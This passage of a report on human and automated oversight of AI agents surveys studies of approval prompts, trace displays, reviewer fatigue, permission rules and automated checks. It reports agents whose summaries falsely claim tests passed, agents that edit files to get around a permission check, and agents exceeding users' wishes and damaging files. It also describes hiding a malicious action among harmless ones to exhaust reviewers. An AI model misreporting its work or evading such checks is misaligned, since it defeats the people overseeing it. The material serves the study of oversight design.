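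In the first study, participants used the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's plan, actions and summaries beside a series of screenshots. They ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to it after doing something else.

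For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

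Participants could also open the full trace. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake easier because it showed a sensible sequence of steps without the details of how the agent had carried them out. The specification helped people focus on the requirements for the answer, but some found it hard to follow without the sequence, and they turned to the full trace more often. People may have scored higher with the specification partly because they spent two extra minutes. Each display was also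 used with a different set of three tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the plain trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

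Reviewers were right 37 times out of 48 with the new design and 35 times with the plain trace. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers.

When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the plain trace. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

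The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly showed it as met. The links helped people reach the supporting passage quickly, but that passage could contain the same mistake. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Some redid the task in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the designs.

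Better organisation has a clearer benefit when people know what they are looking for. In the user study for *AgentGUI*, eight people answered factual questions about agents' traces, such as how long a step took or what files the agent produced, using both AgentGUI and a standard dashboard with the same categories of information. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, although one very low score with the dashboard widened the accuracy gap. A reviewer judging an action isn't given questions like these and has to work out what to ask before any display can help.

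This may be why confidence rose along with missed errors in the Magentic-UI study but became more accurate in the approval experiment, where the organised display correctly showed the decisive connection. Hossain and colleagues measured the accuracy of confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and it fell from 0.210 with the bare prompt to 0.143 with the organised display.

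### A file's position in a code review

In code review, developers inspect a colleague's changes before accepting them. The usual review tools list the changed files alphabetically, so a file's name determines whether reviewers see it early or late.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position in a code review affects whether reviewers find its defects. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. They didn't tell participants about the defects beforehand.

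One defect was that the code gave no 10% discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation said levels 2 to 4 should receive it. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping charge for the UK.

| Defect | Found when its file was first | Found when its file was last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

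The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when its file came last. For the missing "break", the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that developers can recognise a missing "break" as a familiar pattern, but have to compare the code with the documentation to find the discount defect. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that position affects one defect more than the other.

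The first file was visible for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. But most participants denied that a file's position had influenced them (73% for the discount defect), so reviewers are unlikely to correct for the effect by themselves.

Public code reviews show a similar pattern in attention. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 sets of changes on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, and found that files listed later received fewer comments. This remained true after they accounted for the size of the changes and whether a file was a test.

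The effect on missed bugs looks much smaller in everyday projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next set of changes to include it fixed a bug there. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. The files were listed alphabetically, not randomly, so even this small difference may reflect the kinds of files that come late in the alphabet. The measure is also crude, because the later fix might concern a bug that the earlier reviewers could not have seen.

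List length was more strongly associated with attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by 8.7%. If that proportion holds, ten more files lower the odds by about 60%. But reviewers didn't consistently miss fewer bugs when lists were shorter. The missed-bug rate was over 60% for changes of two or three files, 35% for changes of ten, and over 59% for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may leave reviewers without enough context, which resembles the problem with a bare approval prompt. Small and large changes differ in many other ways, though, so ten files isn't a target.

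If position has the same effect in an agent's ten-step plan or a queue of waiting actions, a reviewer is more likely to miss a harmful command in the last item than in the first. Which item comes last may also affect how many problems reviewers find overall. In the code experiment, people found 52% of all defects when the discount file came first and 44% when it came last, though the difference could be due to chance. It would make sense to put the steps that need the most thought at the top.

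### Evidence that reviewers have to open or produce

Reviewers don't always open the evidence in a display. In the second Magentic-UI study, several participants didn't open every screenshot when more than one supported the same point.

The approval experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a prompt shows the exact details and puts the restriction and log behind a button. People who open it do as well as those who had the log in view, and the rest do as well as those who had only the details. If *q* is the share who open it, then

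unsafe approval rate = 43.3% − 10.8% × *q*

The rate is 32.5% if everyone opens the log, about 38% if half do, and about 42% if one in ten does. Opening the log takes a second or two, so most of the harm comes from people who skip it.

Whether people open the log probably depends on what they see before it. Coding agents usually finish with a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the recorded actions in more than 5,000 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the summary alone scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

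Many of the actions a summary leaves out would have been routine, but the larger problem is that a summary can give the reader no reason to look further. According to one summary, all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done. Someone who reads only the summary may therefore miss the departures they would want to check.

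In other cases, reviewers have to produce the evidence themselves. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers oversaw a coding agent and could see all of the requirements and code. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. To find the defect, participants had to reason about the code or test it with an example of their own.

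Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. By contrast, they readily recognised faulty code when a check failed and a comment explained the problem.

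A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but it is based on few people.

### Quantity, order and hidden evidence

Showing more evidence can help or hurt reviewers, depending on what the designer adds. Adding a fact that the decision depends on helps, and the best evidence for this is the fall in unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Adding items of little relevance leaves reviewers less attention for each one, as the comments on long code changes suggest. The logs in the approval experiment had no more than 12 steps, so it is unclear whether a log of 59 actions would help as much or make the decisive entry harder to find.

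Order can matter even when the amount of evidence stays the same. The code review experiment isolates the effect of order best, because the researchers moved the files without changing the code. The organised approval display also changed the order, but it highlighted entries and stated how they were connected too, so any of these changes could explain its possible advantage over the log.

The effect of hiding evidence is the hardest to estimate because none of these experiments gave one group an open log and another group the same log behind a click. The bare prompt shows only how people decide without the evidence. This comparison of open and hidden logs would be simple to run with the invoice request. The researchers could also vary the position of the step that copied the raw rows, to measure the effects of order and hiding together.

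Until someone does this, a designer has good reason to put the user's restriction and that one step on the first screen, next to the request to send report.csv. Reviewers can click to see the rest of the log.

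## How many actions should be sent to a reviewer?

A reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day at ten seconds each spends 33 minutes on approvals. Ten seconds is realistic for short prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action took about eight seconds per prompt. Doubling the width of the buttons in the earlier example would save 26 seconds a day, while cutting the prompts from 200 to 50 would save 25 minutes. But any bad action that the reviewer no longer sees will go ahead unless something else stops it.

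### Many narrow approvals or a few broad ones

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to make each approval cover more actions. Suppose a reviewer has to judge *N* actions and approves them in *k* groups. Each approval has a fixed cost of *F* seconds, for noticing the prompt, choosing an answer and clicking, and each action takes *c* seconds to read and judge:

*T* = *kF* + *cN*

The formula for nested menus has the same structure. One term depends only on the number of items, and the other grows with the number of stops. If each stop adds 3 seconds (*F*) and each action takes 7 seconds (*c*), approving 200 actions one at a time takes 2,000 seconds. Approving them in 20 groups of ten takes 1,460 seconds, nine minutes less.

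A group of actions resembles a menu only in the fixed time it takes. Someone using a menu wants one item and can ignore the rest, but a reviewer has to judge every action in the group. They can save more than the nine minutes only by reading less about each action. The reviewer also gives a single answer for a group of ten, so a careless "Yes" approves one bad action along with nine good ones. The broadest approvals, such as "don't ask again", cover actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet.

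Grouping could make reviewers more alert, because they should reject a larger share of groups than of single actions. If 1% of actions are bad and they occur independently, about 10% of ten-action groups contain at least one bad action. But the reviewer has to find the bad action among the others.

### Approval and rejection rates in use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

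Anthropic interprets the gap between prompts and plans as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but plans also contain more to object to. If a user finds 3% of individual steps unacceptable, a plan with 16 independent steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one unacceptable step. People may also reject a safe plan because they want a different approach.

A rejection rate doesn't show how accurate reviewers are. With prevalence *p*, unsafe approval rate *u* and wrongful rejection rate *w*, the share of proposals that reviewers reject is

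*p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rejection rate. Each row of this table describes 1,000 prompts of which a reviewer rejects 30, or 3%:

| Bad proposals | Bad proposals rejected | Bad proposals approved | Harmless proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 29 |

The reviewer in the top row makes no mistakes, while the one in the bottom row misses nearly every bad proposal. Somebody has to find out which proposals were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

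The 97% also leaves out every action that users have told the agent not to ask about. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. If those are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost blanket permission. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

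A rule that allows Python saves a developer from approving the same harmless test script 50 times a day, but it also allows a script that deletes the project folder. Auto mode doesn't apply the broadest of these rules, so the commands they would allow still go through its check.

### When reviewers get tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how extra reviews could make an agent less safe. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. After *ℓ* reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

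*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before getting tired. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. Turan had labelled 83 of these as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer.

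| Reviews before tiring, *C* | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, for example, the safest policy is to review 80 of the 125 actions. Also reviewing the other 45 catches a few more dangerous actions but tires the reviewer, who then misses more of the dangerous ones among the 80.

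Turan acknowledges that this result describes an assumed reviewer and is not a measurement of people. The testers in Anthropic's August experiment did block fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but they blocked only about 17% at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while people can take a break.

The result also depends on the order in which actions arrive. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, reviewing the rest afterwards would do no harm in this model, because even a tired reviewer catches 20% of the danger that the guard would otherwise let through. A queue of waiting actions can be sorted this way, but a coding agent that stops mid-task usually can't propose its next action until it gets an answer, so there is nothing to sort.

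An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another simulation with a capacity of 25, Turan compared two guards, one that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer and one that sends 26%. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the first guard and never against the second. After about 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both, so sending fewer actions to the reviewer delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

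### How often to check an agent's progress

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the number of checks as a scheduling problem. Their model finds the points at which a user should check a long task in order to finish it correctly in the least time. If the user has verified everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

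*T*(*i*, *j*) = check + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given verified step, and the sum covers every step *m* after *i*, up to *j*. Suppose the user last checked after step 4, checks again after step 8 and finds something wrong. If the first error was at step 6, the user inspects steps 5 and 6, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo steps 6 to 8. A program works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule.

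Frequent checks make errors easier to repair but take time even when nothing is wrong. If each step is 90% reliable, an agent completes four steps without an error 66% of the time. At 99% reliability, it does so 96% of the time, so there is less reason to stop it for a check.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Participants averaged 229 seconds per task with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they averaged with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks. Checking along the way saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but took 4.5% longer when it came late. Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error, so the results may not apply to agents that rarely go wrong.

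The calculations used for menus apply more directly to finding the error. Zhou and colleagues suggest that grouping the log into larger chunks could make diagnosis time grow logarithmically with the number of steps. If a mistake spoils every later step, as their model assumes, a user can check the middle of the log, rule out half of it and repeat. Finding the first error among 16 steps then takes four checks instead of up to 16.

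The model assumes that users always find the error, but participants in a preliminary eight-person study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also accounts only for time. These checks happen after the agent has acted, and redoing the work can't recall an email sent with report.csv attached. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

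### Rules written in advance

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as replying to invitations and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned tasks.

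One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model forwarded. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 |
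| AI model passes on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 |

People who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer out-of-scope actions than people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8 to 32). The main reason was that 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which sent the decision back to the person as a prompt. When prompted, they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. People had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead under rules.

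It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. People who disliked a type of action could set it to "never", which left more willing people to answer the "ask" prompts. But that can't explain the overall result, because the blocking rate of 39.6% includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

All the private-data actions in the experiment were out of scope, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". In other categories, a "never" rule could also stop useful actions. Across all four categories, "never" rules blocked 31 out-of-scope actions and 11 that the tasks required.

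The group with the AI model shows that fewer prompts don't automatically produce better decisions. The model sent reviewers all seven out-of-scope actions and only three others, so 70% of the prompts called for a refusal. Reviewers spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, yet they approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions. The whole session had at most 18 prompts, so there may have been little fatigue to reduce.

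The measure also counts every out-of-scope action as a mistake, although some people may have welcomed the extra help. Among those who were asked to approve or reject each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

### Automated checks

An automated check handles most cases and leaves a few for a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check. A fast filter screens shell commands and most other consequential actions for possible problems, and a slower model reviews those it flags. Anthropic reported that the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use. Adding the slower model reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

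If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The 17% comes from 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

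Miss rates vary widely with the test:

| What the check examined | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not tested |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The last row comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their tasks made clear what the user wanted but not which files or systems the agent was allowed to change. The miss rate rose to 81.0% when they included actions that never reached the check, mostly edits to files inside the project. Agents sometimes edited a file to get the same effect as a command the check would have examined. Ji and colleagues point out that their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because ordinary requests differ from the tasks they used.

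A low interruption rate doesn't show that a check is accurate either. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its automated review mode lead to an interruption. That figure could be low because the check is accurate or because it misses many actions it should flag.

Automated checks, like human reviewers, do better when they can see what an action does. The command "make clean", for instance, might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to an AI model and undoes the command if the model rejects it. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 matching tasks with a harmless tool.

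With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. When the same model had to predict a command's effects instead of seeing them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. Caper therefore gives similar protection with far fewer unnecessary interruptions. Caper can't undo effects that leave the isolated copy, so Wu and colleagues disabled outside network access during the trial runs.

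Having people review everything that the fast filter flags, instead of using the slower model, can let more harm through. For 200 harmless actions a day, reviewers would see 17 prompts, which would take about three minutes. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers caught 45% of the bad actions with the shortest prompt and 76% with the best display. At those rates, the filter and the reviewer together would catch about 42% and 71%, whereas the filter and the slower model together caught 83%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different actions.

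### When agents damage files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. The reports included 158 cases of confirmed harm, along with demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any. Among the incidents and attacks whose reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% caused damage that was at least partly permanent.

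User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't contain the information the user needed (some cases involved both problems). One such prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in the script.

These reports show that users can lose protection either by turning prompts off or by answering prompts that contain too little information. The counts don't show that automatic approval is riskier than manual approval, because people seldom report a session in which nothing went wrong and nobody knows how many sessions of each kind took place.

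Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the end of the session, when the user reviews them together. The system interrupts the user earlier only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a password file. In their tests, the agent noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's approval.

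This replaces many narrow approvals with one broad one, and the user can see the changes instead of guessing them from commands. It works less well for actions outside the file system. When Wu and colleagues tested the design on a different set of tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval, because the agent couldn't take back passwords and keys it had already sent.

### Keeping manual review for high-stakes actions

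A simple comparison shows which actions are worth a person's time. If *p* is the chance that an action is bad, *h* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *K* the time lost if nobody does and *t* the time a review takes, then reviewing saves time on average when

*p* × *h* × *K* > *t*

Suppose that 1% of actions are bad and the reviewer catches half of them. If a mistake would take two minutes to undo, a review saves an average of only 0.6 seconds, so a ten-second prompt wastes time. If a mistake would take ten hours to undo, a review saves an average of three minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. Some losses, such as exposing a client's data, are hard to measure in hours, which is another reason to review actions that could cause them.

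High-stakes actions may also be rare enough for people to review properly. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its public API, an agent that performs 200 actions a day would perform one or two irreversible ones. Reviewing those for two minutes each would take about three minutes a day, compared with 33 minutes for reviewing all 200 at ten seconds each.

Anthropic made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its error analysis supports this advice, because the automated check often misjudged whether the user had agreed to an action. A user who reads the request carefully can settle that directly.

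The benefit of human review depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewers catch. Suppose the automated check misses 17% of dangerous actions. Reviewers who catch only 5% of those, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, reduce the share that gets through to about 16%, while reviewers who catch 76% reduce it to about 4%. For the invoice email, the agent should therefore stop before sending report.csv even if the automated check has approved it, and the prompt should show the raw rows beside the user's instruction to send only summary totals.
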